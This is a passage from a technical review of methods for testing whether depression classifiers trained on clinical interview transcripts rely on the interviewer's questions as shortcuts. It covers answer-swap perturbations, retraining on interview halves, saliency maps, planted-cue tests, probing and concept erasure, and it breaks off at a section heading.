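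Testing question templates requires a list of questions the model may rely on. Watawana and colleagues found that their interviewer-only graph network concentrated on three of Ellie's questions: how the participant copes, whether they still go to therapy, and whether therapy is useful. Paraphrasing keeps a question's meaning but breaks the template, so "do you still go to therapy now" might become "are you seeing anyone about this at the moment". Masking removes both the wording and the meaning. If the prediction changes after a paraphrase, the model has learned the wording. If it changes only after masking, the model responds to the question's meaning, and a new interviewer who asks about therapy in other words could still trigger that response.

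Researchers can test for reliance on the interviewer's questions by adding a follow-up associated with depression, "do you still go to therapy now", to the transcripts of controls who said they had never had a diagnosis. They also add a short reply, such as "no i never have", unless the model reads only the interviewer's turns. The added text doesn't suggest that the person is more depressed, so the prediction should rise no more than it does after a neutral question is added. McCoy and colleagues used a similar method on sentence pairs, creating cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

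The reverse edit, deleting follow-up questions from a depressed participant's transcript, is harder to interpret. Keeping the participant's replies reveals the deleted questions, but removing them also takes away some of the participant's language. Running both versions at least shows how much of the effect comes from the replies.

When a model has an input limit, edits that change the length of a transcript can also change which turns the model receives. An added question may push the last few turns past the limit, and deleting the interviewer's lines makes room for more of the patient's speech. In *It Hears, It Sees too* (2025), a study of a depression model that uses sound and video, removing the interviewer's turns improved detection only when the recorded segments were too long to fit in the model's input, and made it worse in short segments. Comparing the edit with a random edit of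 the same length helps rule out the input limit as the reason a prediction changed.

### The answer-swap experiment

In *Towards automatic text-based estimation of depression through symptom prediction*, Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2023) ran a perturbation test on the question "Have you been diagnosed with depression?" in DAIC-WOZ. Their model reads both speakers' turns, predicts a score for each of the eight PHQ-8 symptoms and applies the usual cut-off to the total. Its macro-F1 on the 47 test interviews averaged 73.9 out of 100 over five training runs.

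The researchers suspected a shortcut because depressed participants and others answered the question differently. They sorted the answers into "yes", "no" and "other", using "other" for answers that avoided the question or added details. They replaced each "yes" with a randomly chosen "no" answer and each "no" with a "yes", and swapped the "other" answers with one another. They ran the model on the edited test interviews without retraining it. Macro-F1 fell by only 0.52%, and micro-F1, which equals accuracy here, did not change. The average error in the predicted PHQ-8 total rose by 0.06 points from 3.78.

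Milintsevich and colleagues conclude that their model did not use this question and the explicit answers to it as a shortcut. In their saliency maps, which estimate how much each turn affects a prediction, the turn with this question was also rarely among the most important. Their conclusion is reasonable for the question they tested.

Some predictions did change, however, because macro-F1 can change while accuracy stays the same only if the model gets at least one new person right and at least one new person wrong. A model that found one fewer depressed participant and wrongly flagged one fewer control would lose between about half a point and one point of macro-F1, so the number of flips may be very small. But larger numbers of flips in opposite directions could also cancel, and only a flip rate would rule that out. The "other" answers also weaken the test, because exchanging them doesn't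 turn a "yes" into a "no". The lack of a matched random edit matters less, because such an edit checks whether an effect has another cause, and here there was hardly any effect.

The main limit is that the edit left in place Ellie's follow-up questions, which matter most for the shortcut. After a "yes" became a "no", the transcript could still contain "how long ago were you diagnosed" and "do you still go to therapy now", along with the participant's replies. A model could rely on these follow-ups and not use the question about the diagnosis, as the interviewer-only graph network of Burdisso and colleagues did in one interview. Such a model would pass the answer-swap test, so the experiment is evidence against a shortcut through the answer but not through the follow-ups.

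To cover both, a team can make four versions of each transcript. The table shows the probabilities that three invented models predict for a depressed participant who said "yes".

| Version | Model uses the answer | Model uses the follow-ups | Either cue is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Answer changed to "no" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Follow-ups removed | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
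| Both edits | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A model that used neither cue would stay at 0.8 throughout. Milintsevich and colleagues ran only the tests in the first two rows, where such a model would give the same results as the last two models in the table.

The model in the last column illustrates a general objection to perturbation tests. When cues are redundant and a team removes them one at a time, the model can still use the others, so each cue seems not to matter. The team can avoid this by first removing every suspected cue together. If the predictions change no more than they do after matched random edits, the model probably does not depend on any of those cues, and the team can stop. If they change more, the team can put the cues back one by one to see which are enough to restore the original predictions. Three cues give eight possible versions of each transcript, which software can easily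 handle. This approach still can't detect cues the team didn't suspect.

### Are edited transcripts too strange?

Another objection is that edited transcripts are unlike anything in the training data. In a real interview, a participant who says they have never had a diagnosis is not then asked when they were diagnosed. A model may behave unpredictably on such text, so a changed prediction might result from the unfamiliar text and not show how the model treats real interviews. An unchanged prediction is also ambiguous, since the model may have failed to interpret the edited part.

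Matched random edits deal with some of this, provided they are about as strange as the main edit. A random question inserted in the middle of an unrelated topic is odd in much the same way as a therapy question inserted there. Because Ellie has a small repertoire, a team can also write edits that could have occurred in a real interview. It can replace the therapy question with "could you tell me more about that", which Ellie says in other interviews, instead of masking it with a blank. It can also copy a follow-up and a suitable reply from another control's interview, since Ellie asked some controls the therapy question.

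Researchers can also test for shortcuts without editing the transcript. Pan, Xia and Chan (2026), in *They Are Not the Same*, did this for models that identify which earlier remark in a conversation caused a speaker's emotion. They suspected that the models favoured remarks that were close to the emotional one and shared words with it, so they collected existing remarks that fitted this description but were not causes. They compared these with distant remarks that were real causes, and with others that helped to explain the emotion. Models trained only to separate causes from non-causes gave higher scores to the nearby remarks that did not help to explain the emotion.

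The equivalent for interviews is to compare controls whom the interviewer asked about therapy with depressed participants who never got the question. If a classifier flags the controls more often, it is probably relying on the question. The invented clinic described earlier would have 20 such cases in 100 interviews: 14 of the 70 controls got the follow-up, and 6 of the 30 depressed people did not. The test sets of the real corpora have about half as many interviews. The two groups may also differ in other ways. For instance, a control with a history of therapy may talk more like a depressed person, even with a low PHQ-8 score. These cases are a useful check on an editing experiment, but they are too few and differ in too many ways to replace it.

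### Retraining on half of each interview

Retraining avoids the problem of strange transcripts because the model is trained and tested on text with the same gaps. Burdisso and colleagues used it to find where in an interview Ellie's questions are informative. They cut each interview in half, then trained one new Longformer on the first halves and another on the second halves. These are the macro-F1 scores on the 35 development interviews.

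| Words used | First half | Second half | Whole interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Participant | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The second half of Ellie's lines was as useful as all of them, and much more useful than the first half. This fits the interviews, where the personal questions about mental health mostly come after the midpoint. The participants' words were only slightly more informative in the second half, with a gap of 0.06, or about two people. All six scores are probably too high, since the researchers again chose the best of 100 settings on these same interviews. Even so, the gap of 0.24 between the two halves of Ellie's lines is much harder to explain by chance.

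The midpoint cut falls at different questions in different interviews. Extra follow-ups lengthen the later part of the conversation and push the midpoint further down the script, so the first half of an interview with many follow-ups would contain a few more standard questions. A model could learn something from that difference, but this would help the first-half model, so it cannot explain why that model did so badly. A team repeating the experiment could avoid the issue by cutting every transcript just before the question about a diagnosis.

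The participants' scores also show redundancy in real data. Removing the second half of what the participants said lowered macro-F1 from 0.72 to 0.67, and removing the first half raised it to 0.73. Each half contained most of the useful information, so a new model could do without the other. The small changes therefore don't show that either half was unimportant.

An unchanged score after retraining doesn't show that the original model ignored the removed part of the transcript, because the new model may have learned to use a substitute. Editing the original model's input avoids this problem because the model isn't retrained. For example, if a team took the Longformer trained on all of Ellie's lines and replaced only the questions about therapy in its input, a large change in its predictions would show that it used those questions, even if a retrained model could score as well using others.

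Editing the transcript also avoids the noise that retraining adds. Retrained models differ for reasons unrelated to the cue, as the interviewer-only Longformer's very different scores in two papers suggest. A perturbation test compares one model's predictions for the same person before and after an edit, so differences between training runs can't cause the change. But the result applies only to that model. Another training run might produce a model that relies on something else, so teams should repeat the edits on models from several runs.

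The two methods are most useful when their results differ. If an interviewer-only model predicts depression well on new interviews, but editing the questions barely affects a model trained on both speakers, the questions contain a usable cue that this two-speaker model doesn't seem to depend on. If the interviewer-only model does badly but the edits change many predictions, the two-speaker model may be combining questions with answers, or it may have learned a pattern from the training interviews that doesn't hold in new ones.

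### Language models that work from instructions

Many recent studies prompt a general-purpose language model with a transcript instead of training a classifier. For example, they may ask the model to fill in the PHQ-8 on the participant's behalf. Without a training step, researchers have no retrained version to compare, so editing the transcript is the main test for shortcuts.

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 have run such a test on clinical interviews, and apparently none has swapped speaker labels or reordered turns for an instructed model. Some teams remove the interviewer's turns. In *Detecting PTSD in Clinical Interviews*, Chen, Ben-Zeev and colleagues (2025) gave the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 only the participants' side of DAIC-WOZ so that questions from Ellie, the interviewer, would not confound the results. This is a sensible precaution, but without a second run on the full interviews,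 it does not show whether the questions would have influenced the model. In *Reading between the Lines* (2026), one language model rated dementia severity slightly better from automatic transcripts than from human ones, with an average error of 1.17 instead of 1.29. The automatic transcripts lacked markers of conversational structure, but they also included pauses, so the effect of the missing markers is unknown.

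Lin provides the most thorough comparison. The study tested 11 open models on 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews, combining them with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules. Each combination was applied to the participant's words alone and to the whole conversation. The table shows the median share of participants whose screening decision changed when Lin changed one part of the set-up. In the last column, every version flags the same number of people, so decisions don't change merely because one version gives higher scores overall.

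| Change | At the usual cut-off of 10 | With equal numbers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Add Ellie's lines | 11% | 17% |
| Instruct the model to act as a psychiatrist | 7% | 8% |
| Reverse the answer letters | 20% | 21% |
| Use a different model | 35% | 25% |

Reversing the letters makes A stand for "nearly every day" instead of "not at all". This has no clinical meaning, yet it changed more decisions than adding everything Ellie said. Without this comparison, the 17% could easily be mistaken for strong evidence that the models rely on the interviewer. The comparison is harsh, though, because these fairly small models handled letters badly. Their median AUC was 0.78 with digits, 0.71 with letters and 0.66 with reversed letters. Adding Ellie's lines had about twice the effect of the mild change of wording in the psychiatrist instruction, so something in them probably did matter.

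The models may have used Ellie's lines to understand short answers, rather than inferring depression from the follow-up questions. The full version also labelled each turn "Interviewer" or "Participant", while the participant-only version had no labels, so two cues changed together. Lin's analysis of the scores suggests that any common effect was small. Adding Ellie's lines did not consistently raise or lower the ratings. Shifts that affected the same participants across models, instructions and formats accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in scores, or a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on the 24-point scale. This share would presumably have been larger if most of the models had inferred depression from the therapy questions. The weak result from Ellie's lines alone, just short of the AUC of 0.60 that Lin had predicted, also suggests a small effect.

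The clinician's words seem to reveal more in ordinary medical visits. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, estimate the risk of depression from recordings of 1,108 primary care visits. In 253 of these visits, the patient had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. The AUC was 0.736 for the patient's words, 0.743 for the words of the doctor and other staff, and 0.774 for everyone's words together. A standard formula gives each figure a standard error of about 0.02, so the two sides were about equally informative. The model was not trained on these visits, so it must have used general knowledge of what clinicians say to depressed patients.

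Several factors could explain the difference from Lin's result. Doctors are free to repeat a patient's complaint or discuss antidepressants, whereas Ellie has a fixed set of lines. Patients filled in the PHQ-9 during the visit, so some doctors may have known or discussed the answers. The software that separated the speakers may have misattributed some of the patients' words to the doctors. The study also used only one set of instructions, and Lin's results show how much that choice can matter.

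The same researchers tested the effect of position without retraining by shortening the transcripts. With only the first 128 tokens of each side, the AUC was 0.675 for patients and 0.587 for clinicians. The clinicians' words became as predictive as the patients' only over the full visit. As in the second half of Ellie's interviews, the clinician's side became more informative once the patient had said something the clinician could respond to.

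A better test of an instructed model would keep the speaker labels in every version and change only the questions. A team could give the model three versions of each DAIC-WOZ interview: the original, one with the therapy follow-ups replaced by neutral lines from Ellie's repertoire, and one with an equal number of other questions replaced. The team should fix the model version and use digits for the answers, then repeat the comparison with several wordings of the instructions. Running the same input twice is too weak a control, because in one of Lin's checks that changed only 1 decision in 500, while changes with no clinical meaning altered about 1 in 5.

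## Evidence from explanations of individual predictions

Researchers can edit a cue only if they already suspect it. Attribution methods can suggest which cues to test by scoring how much each word or turn in a transcript contributed to the model's prediction. Researchers can then add up the scores by speaker and by time.

Suppose a method gives the six lines of the invented interview about sleep and treatment scores of 0.02, 0.10, 0.03, 0.08, 0.25 and 0.02. The interviewer's three lines add up to 0.30 and the participant's to 0.20, so most of the evidence is in the interviewer's words. Line 5, the question about whether the participant is still getting treatment, accounts for half of the total.

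### Keyword maps of whole interviews

The graph networks of Burdisso and colleagues make this kind of analysis easy because they classify words as well as interviews. If Ã is the matrix of links between words and interviews, the two rounds of mixing are:

$$H = \sigma(\tilde{A} W_0), \qquad Z = \text{softmax}(\tilde{A} H W_1)$$

Here W₀ and W₁ are learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The first round gives every word and interview 64 numbers (H). The second gives each of them two probabilities (Z), one for "depressed" and one for "control". Training uses only the interviews' labels, so the probabilities for words are a by-product.

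The researchers counted a word as a keyword if its probability of "depressed" was above one half. They plotted keyword density from the start (0%) to the end (100%) of each interview, with one column per interview. In the interviewer-only map for DAIC-WOZ, almost every depressed participant's column has a dense patch, usually in a single stretch after the midpoint, and the controls' columns look clearly different. Most of these patches fall where Ellie asks about past experiences with mental health problems. The participant-only map has no consistent pattern across interviews.

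Burdisso and colleagues illustrate the map with a passage from interview 381, in the development set. In this passage, described earlier, Ellie follows up on a childhood diagnosis of depression, and the network relies on four of her questions but not on the one about the diagnosis.

That omission makes sense because, as Milintsevich and colleagues note, every interview includes the diagnosis question. Its presence therefore cannot separate depressed participants from controls, whereas the presence of the follow-ups can. The network also gives a word the same score wherever it occurs, so "diagnosed" and "depression" were evidently not keywords, although they are the most clinical words Ellie uses in the passage.

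Watawana and colleagues drew the same maps for ANDROIDS and E-DAIC and again found narrow bands for the interviewer and faint, widespread activity for the participant. The bands fall on questions about coping and therapy in E-DAIC, and about family, the past week and work in ANDROIDS. The E-DAIC network responded little to questions about PTSD, symptoms and reasons for seeking help. In ANDROIDS, the timing of the bands varies between interviews, and the topics are less obviously linked to psychiatric history. One keyword in the printed ANDROIDS excerpt is "cosa" ("what"), which has no clinical meaning, so the network may have learned how particular interviewers phrase their questions.

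Some of the contrast between speakers would appear regardless of what the networks had learned. Ellie repeats a small vocabulary in a roughly fixed order, so almost any set of her words would cluster at certain points, while participants can use a much larger vocabulary at any time. A team could measure this effect by redrawing the map with randomly chosen words of similar frequency. The two DAIC-WOZ networks' vocabularies also differed, since the best participant-only network had only 250 words, chosen for their association with the label, and the interviewer-only network's words were selected by another method.

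A keyword's score is also not quite the same as its contribution to a prediction. The second round of mixing averages over a word's neighbours, so "go" could become a keyword mainly because Ellie says it in the same question as "therapy". The maps also leave out words that favour a "control" prediction. In the E-DAIC control interview described earlier, the map highlights the therapy question even though the participant is not depressed. The questions that follow it may favour "control", but a map of "depressed" keywords cannot show that.

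Watawana and colleagues also conclude that interviewer-only models exploit the positions of questions. But the graph network ignores word order, so its bands show only where the questions occur, not that the network uses their position. Independent evidence supports the main finding for DAIC-WOZ: a Longformer retrained on the second half of Ellie's lines did as well as one trained on all of them. They did not repeat that check on the other two corpora.

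### Saliency maps for a model that reads both speakers

Most networks do not produce a probability for each word, so researchers have to calculate attributions from the trained model. Let f be the model's output for "depressed" and xᵢ the vector that represents word or turn i. Gradient saliency measures how much the output would respond to a tiny change in that vector:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert$$

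Integrated gradients averages the gradient over m steps from an uninformative baseline b, such as a blank text, to the real input:

$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\left(b + \tfrac{r}{m}(x - b)\right)$$

A transformer's attention weights are positive numbers that add up to 1, and they determine how much information one position in the text receives from each of the others. They show where information came from but not which class it favoured.

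These methods can disagree even about a simple model. Suppose the output is min(1, a + b), where a is 1 if Ellie asks one follow-up and b is 1 if she asks another. If she asks both, a tiny change to a or b leaves the output at 1, so gradient saliency is zero for both questions. Integrated gradients, starting from a transcript with neither question, gives each 0.5. An editing test that removed one question would find no effect.

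Milintsevich and colleagues calculated gradient saliency for each turn in the DAIC-WOZ test interviews, separately for each of the eight symptoms their model predicts. The most important turns were usually about symptoms and lay near the middle of the interview. This fits the script, in which Ellie starts with general questions to build trust and moves away from depression at the end. The top turns were about diagnosis for one participant with severe symptoms and about sleep for one who was not depressed. But the diagnosis question seldom ranked high overall, which is consistent with the tiny effect of swapping its answers.

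This does not necessarily contradict the keyword maps, because the interviewer-only network also ignored the diagnosis question in interview 381. Both analyses highlight roughly the same part of the conversation. The saliency results don't show how much of the importance belongs to Ellie's follow-ups and how much to the participants' replies. The researchers could help answer this by calculating totals by speaker from the maps they already have.

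The saliency maps were almost identical for all eight symptoms, even though people do not talk about their sleep and their sense of failure in the same turns. Much of this similarity probably arises because the model compresses the whole interview into one vector before predicting any symptom. The maps for appetite and movement highlighted the same region as the others, although the model's predictions for these two symptoms were barely better than always predicting the average (relative errors of 0.97 and 0.98, where 1 means no improvement). A saliency map can therefore look reasonable even when the prediction it explains is nearly useless.

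### Tests with planted cues

Researchers can check whether an attribution method finds what a model relies on only if they already know what that is. They therefore train a model on data in which they have planted a cue.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted artificial words into film reviews and online comments. The label depended on one word in the simplest version, on two words appearing together in another, and on the order of two words in the third. Models trained on this data correctly classified nearly 100% of new examples with planted words. Models trained on the original data got 50%, so the planted words must have made the difference.

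The researchers then ranked the words in each text by attribution and measured precision, the share of the top one or two words that were planted. These are the results for one set of film reviews averaging about 200 words. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads text in order.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
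|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient for each word by that word's vector. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions.

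Gradient saliency was clearly the best method for BERT, but for the LSTM it typically found only one word of a pair. Small changes in settings also affected the results. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, cut precision on the single word from 0.99 to about 0.4. With integrated gradients, changing the baseline from a mask symbol to padding cut precision from 0.99 to 0.28.

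It is unclear which of these results applies to the model of Milintsevich and colleagues, which reads each turn with a relative of BERT and combines the turns with an LSTM. A team that is unsure which results apply to its own model should run the planted-cue test on that architecture. It could add a harmless fixed line, such as a remark about the microphone, to copies of some training interviews, let that line determine their labels, and check whether the attributions highlight it.

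More recent experiments have also given mixed results. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the reviews. With names planted in only 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points when a name pointed to the wrong label. LIME and a new method based on the model's attention separated planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did.

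The researchers warn that their new method may give a high score to a full stop at the end of a text, because the model has gathered information from earlier words at that position. In an interview, a high score on a participant's "no" could likewise come from the interviewer's preceding question. Adding up the scores by speaker would then wrongly attribute the interviewer's cue to the participant.

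Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, used a cue more like something in a clinical file. They trained a classifier on images paired with short text records, and in 2% of cases a line beginning "Site:" revealed the label. They scored each explanation method from 0 to 1 on how well the text it highlighted overlapped with that line. A gradient method scored 0.24, and KernelSHAP, which hides parts of the input much as LIME does, scored 0.62. Their own method, which searches for edits that change the prediction, scored 1.00. However, it replaces whole lines at a time, which makes a perfect overlap easier when the cue is a whole line.

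All these text experiments planted words as shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues explain that they chose such cues because attribution methods score words, and they doubt that people could spot even a simple rule about position from a dozen highlights. If a model relies on the number of turns, or on how questions and answers alternate, no particular word carries the cue, and the attributions might be spread over the whole transcript.

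### Cues that nobody suspected

In the experiments above, the researchers knew which words to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where the user does not know the spurious cue. They used images, including hand X-rays on which a hospital tag marked one age group. Attribution maps usually highlighted the tag when an image contained it, but showed no clear sign of a problem with the model when the tag was absent. The maps also tended to highlight the tag for models that did not rely on it, so a highlight could be a false alarm.

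They also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers relied on a planted cue. People who had not heard about possible cues gave these classifiers a median rating of 4 when they saw only the predictions and 3 when they saw any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among people who knew which cues to look for, those shown gradient maps still gave a median of 3. Only those shown results from a method that tests for named concepts rejected the model, with a median of 2.

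*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more positive assessment, proposing that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown cues. Work of this kind compares explanations from a model that uses a cue with those from a model that does not. A clinical team rarely has a model known not to use the cue, so methods that do better in these tests may not help it much.

Explanations of individual predictions can fail when a prediction depends on a cue being absent. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by a patch planted in the training images. When it misclassified an image without the patch, a saliency map could not show why, because there was no patch to highlight. The same would happen if a classifier missed a depressed participant because Ellie never asked about therapy. In the dementia recordings where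 the interviewer said nothing, the silence may be the cue. Researchers therefore need to compare transcripts that contain the cue with ones that don't.

Collecting attributions from many examples makes patterns easier to see. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tested this with sound recordings in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They trained five classifiers, each on a target sound that always came with a particular background sound, such as applause with laughter or birdsong with wind. Four did significantly worse when the background sound was missing, so the researchers concluded that those four had learned a shortcut and that the fifth, trained on dog sounds with ticking clocks, had not.

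They then tried to recover the shortcuts in three steps:

1. They masked parts of each recording to find which moments mattered most to the classifier, and kept the top 10%.
2. Six audio-language models described what could be heard in those moments.
3. A text model looked for concepts that recurred across 30 recordings of each class, and the researchers kept those that came up with at least three of the six audio models.

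The method correctly identified laughter, male speech and speaking as three of the four shortcuts. For birdsong, it returned "continuous sound" instead of wind, and someone would have to listen to the recordings to work out what that meant.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but for a classifier without a shortcut, they required only that the target sound appear among the concepts. The applause classifier without a shortcut also produced "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The researchers traced "beep" to music that the masking had cut off, and the "explosion" was probably the applause. An auditor who did not know which shortcuts had been planted might have spent a long time investigating these extra concepts.

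A team could adapt the method to interviews by collecting the highest-scoring turns from all the depressed participants and having a language model list the questions that recur. This is similar to the keyword maps, but it would work with any text classifier. It would still miss cues that no single turn contains.

*UNMASK* (2026) describes another approach, which might also cover structural cues. A language model proposes possible surface cues as small programs that return true or false for any text. The system then makes minimal edits to check whether a trained classifier relies on each cue. Its experiments use sentence pairs and online comments. For interviews, such a program could check for a question about stopping therapy. It could also check whether the interviewer spoke more than 50 times, which no highlighted word can express.

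Looking for unusual explanations is less promising for the cues in DAIC-WOZ. Hasić and colleagues flag predictions whose balance between image and text differs from the model's usual pattern. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, this method caught about 74% of the predictions that followed the "Site:" line. But they caution that common shortcuts can look typical. Ellie's follow-ups cluster in almost every depressed participant's interview, so the explanations of a model that relied on them would not look unusual.

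### What concentrated and diffuse evidence can mean

If a model's evidence falls in a narrow band of the interview, the model may be relying on a few follow-up questions. It may also be relying on participants' descriptions of their sleep and mood, because people tend to discuss their symptoms in the part of the interview where the interviewer asks about them. The second explanation can't apply to the interviewer-only networks, which never receive the participants' words. For a model that reads both speakers, such as that of Milintsevich and colleagues, a band in the middle of the interview fits either explanation.

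If scores within the band are high for "do you still go to therapy now" and low for the replies, the model is more likely to be using the question itself. Controls whom Ellie asked the same question are especially informative. If the question scores as high for them as for depressed participants, whatever they answered, this strengthens the suspicion. Researchers can then edit the question to test whether the prediction depends on it.

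Diffuse evidence is just as ambiguous, because cues other than language can also be spread over an entire interview. Watawana and colleagues take the scattered keywords of the participant-only networks as a sign that these models use genuine features of the participants' language, and they may be right. But a classifier that relied on the length of the participant's turns would also draw on every turn. One that relied on a particular transcriber's habits, or on speech recognition errors at a particular clinic, would use cues that occur throughout the interview.

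The participants' words can also repeat the interviewer's cue, as when the participant in interview 381 talks about having stopped therapy. If "therapy" and "psychiatrist" were among the participant-only keywords, those models would be partly detecting psychiatric history, just as the interviewer-only models do. A heatmap shows only where the keywords occur, so researchers have to read the keyword list to check for this.

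## Evidence from a model's internal representations

Before a classifier makes a prediction, it turns the transcript into lists of numbers, called representations. Researchers can search these for structural cues, including cues that highlighting individual words would not reveal. If they find a cue, such as whether the interviewer asked about therapy, they need further tests to show that the prediction depends on it, because models store much information that they never use.

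### Probing for a cue

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on another model's representations to find out what information they contain. For a transcript classifier, the procedure is:

1. Run the transcripts through the trained classifier without changing it.
2. Save a vector (a list of numbers) for each turn, such as the average of the vectors for its words.
3. Label each turn with its speaker, the type of question it contains or answers, or the phase of the interview.
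4. Train the probe on the turns of some participants and test it on those of others.

The graph network of Burdisso and colleagues has no vectors for individual turns, but it computes 64 numbers for each interview. A team could train a probe to predict from those numbers whether Ellie asked about therapy.

A Longformer receives the position of every word, so a probe will probably recover the interview phase regardless of what the model has learned about depression. Predicting the question type from the participant's answer is more informative, especially if the same probe is also run on the Longformer before it is trained on interviews. If the probe does equally well on both versions, the information was already there before the depression training.

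A powerful probe can also learn a task by itself, with little help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. In their control task, each distinct word got a random tag that it kept wherever it occurred, so a probe could do well only by memorising words. They defined

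$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the large network could have learned almost any labelling. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives the same formula.

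For interviews, a team would assign a random type to each of Ellie's questions, so "do you still go to therapy now" might be labelled small talk every time it appears. A probe that scores 0.93 on the real types and 0.58 on the random ones has a selectivity of 0.35, while one that scores 0.94 and 0.91 has a selectivity of only 0.03.

Low selectivity is hard to interpret, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the information needed for random labels. This objection applies strongly to Ellie, who has only 191 utterances, because a vector that identifies the exact question is enough to look up any label, real or random. A better test would use questions that the probe was not trained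 on. Their random labels would be unpredictable, but a probe that uses a general signal of question type should still predict their real labels.

Question type is also correlated with interview phase, since Ellie asks most of her questions about mental health after the midpoint. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models' step-by-step reasoning, where the outcome its probes predict is more common at early positions. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat this control, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. A team with interviews could shuffle question types among turns from the same tenth of the conversation. A probe that still beats the shuffled version is detecting more than the phase.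 *Refit the Probe* (2026) moves whole sequences of labels from one input to another and repeats this ten times. For interviews, that would preserve the usual order of Ellie's questions but break the link between the labels and what she asked each person.

### Erasing a cue

To test whether a prediction depends on a cue, researchers can erase the cue from the representation and let the rest of the model continue as usual. If a linear probe detects the cue along a direction w of length 1, they replace each vector h with

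$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

The new vector has no component along w, so that probe can no longer detect the cue. Another probe might still detect it along a different direction, so one projection is rarely enough to remove the cue.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's final representations, removed the probe's directions, and repeated this with new probes until none did more than one percentage point better than always giving the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

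| Erased property | Probe accuracy before (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal (%) | Word accuracy, property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a model contains but does not use. The probe identified them with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer, yet erasing them did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property hurt performance.

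Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations matter for word prediction, but only about five points of the loss in the first row are specific to grammar. The rest also occurs in the random control, because BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions and removing any 738 of them nearly destroys the model. The result for parts of speech is much stronger, because random removal lowered performance by less than five points and targeted removal lowered it by 32.

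A later method, *LEACE* (2023), removes far less. It relies on a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a cue exactly when the average vector is the same for every value of the cue:

$$E[h' \mid Z = 1] = E[h' \mid Z = 0]$$

Here Z is the cue, such as whether the interviewer asked about therapy. LEACE makes these averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors. In a repeat of the part-of-speech experiment with 18 tags, it removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of the older method removed 360 and still left some of the information. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses parts of speech. Erasure did the most damage at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with the older method. This difference suggests that some of the earlier damage came from removing too much.

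Neither guarantee covers nonlinear classifiers, and both hold only for the data used to fit the eraser. The second limit is serious for a corpus like DAIC-WOZ, which has only 107 training interviews. If each interview is represented by one vector of 768 numbers, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Fitting the eraser on individual turns provides more data, but turns from one person are not independent, so the team should check the result on new participants.

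The original classifier also has to stay fixed. In one experiment in *LEACE*, a classifier predicted people's professions from vectors representing their short biographies. Erasing gender from the vectors reduced the gap between men and women in correct predictions from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the final classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy slightly, but the gap widened again to 0.158. The new classifier was evidently using other information related to gender, just as a retrained transcript classifier can use a substitute for a deleted cue.

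### When the cue and the diagnosis overlap

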